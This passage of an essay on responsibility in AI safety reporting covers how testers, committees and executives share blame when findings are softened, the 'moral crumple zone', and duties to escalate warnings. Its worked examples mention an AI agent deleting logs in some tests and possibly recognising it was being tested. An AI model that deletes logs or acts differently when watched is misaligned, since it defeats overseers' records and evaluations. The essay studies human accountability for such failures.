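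In the log-deletion example, "3 of 200" became "rare logging irregularities, with mitigations in place". The report writer shortened the finding, a committee added the mitigations, and the executive removed the numbers. Each can truthfully say that their edit was small. On Thompson's approach, each is responsible for that edit if they could have foreseen what the board would take from it, and the executive's responsibility for the release doesn't reduce anyone else's. In later work, Thompson also wanted organisations to make particular people responsible for the design of their procedures. An AI company could apply this by naming one person to compare the board's version of each serious finding with the tester's original.

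Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies people's work with automated systems, named this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but operators believed it was closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Accounts of the accident nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

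In an AI company, the person unfairly blamed for a failure might be an employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions an hour, or a tester who signs a report after two days with the model. But a low-ranking employee still deserves some of the blame if they had clear evidence, enough time and the power to stop the agent, and approved its actions anyway. Before blaming the person nearest to the failure, investigators should check whether that person had all three.

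### Who answers for what

Suppose the tester accurately reports a 1% to 4% chance of harm alongside the 2% threshold, and the executive releases the model without reading the report. The executive is responsible for both the release and the failure to read the report. The tester has done most of her job, but if she has reason to think the report went unread, she should say so and, if that fails, go to someone with the power to intervene. Before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers' objections never reached the officials who could have stopped it.

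The analyst's duty to escalate is weaker if the executive has read the report, understood it and disagreed. She can't expect to win every dispute about values. But the possibility of severe harm to people outside the company can still justify taking the matter to the board or a regulator. The executive should record the reason for going ahead in enough detail that a later reader can tell disagreement from neglect.

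Suppose an executive follows a report stating that the agent deleted no logs in final testing, but the report omits that the test servers made deletion impossible. The writer is responsible for the false impression, even though the statement is true. The executive has a good excuse, unless they gave the team two days for a two-week test or had made it clear that bad news was unwelcome. If the testers instead used sound methods, reported the limits of those methods and missed the problem by bad luck, there may be nobody who did anything wrong.

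The decision-maker should ask what the test could not have detected. The analyst should correct any misunderstanding of the findings as soon as she learns of it, even if the model is already on sale.

Suppose the summary gives a low deletion rate, and only an appendix on page 61 mentions that the agent may have recognised the test. The writer can't defend herself by pointing to the appendix if she knew that the executive reads only summaries. The executive also bears some responsibility if they chose to read only the summary for a high-stakes release. If company rules limited the summary to half a page, leaving no room for caveats, whoever wrote the rules shares the responsibility.

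A short conversation could prevent most of this. The writer can ask the executive to name the conditions the approval depends on. If the executive doesn't mention test recognition, the writer knows that the executive hasn't understood the caveat, and can raise it before the launch. The written decision should then include the condition and the name of the person who will check it.

Some warnings mainly shift blame. Suppose the tester ends every report with "catastrophic misuse cannot be ruled out". The sentence is true and will protect her if something goes wrong, but it doesn't help the executive choose between one model and another, and it makes her next serious warning look routine. She is responsible for weakening that warning. An executive who ignores the sentence after seeing it in forty reports has done little wrong, but must still consider any specific evidence that comes with it,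 whatever the tester's motive for including it.

Executives can shift blame too, by asking the tester to sign a statement that a model is "safe" and later pointing to her signature. She should sign only for what she tested, and the executive should sign for the decision to release. Companies encourage both habits if they punish people for missed problems but never for useless warnings or vague approvals. When a tester raises a serious warning, she should therefore state the evidence, how likely she thinks the harm is, and what she wants the executive to do. An executive who declines should write down which of those points they reject.
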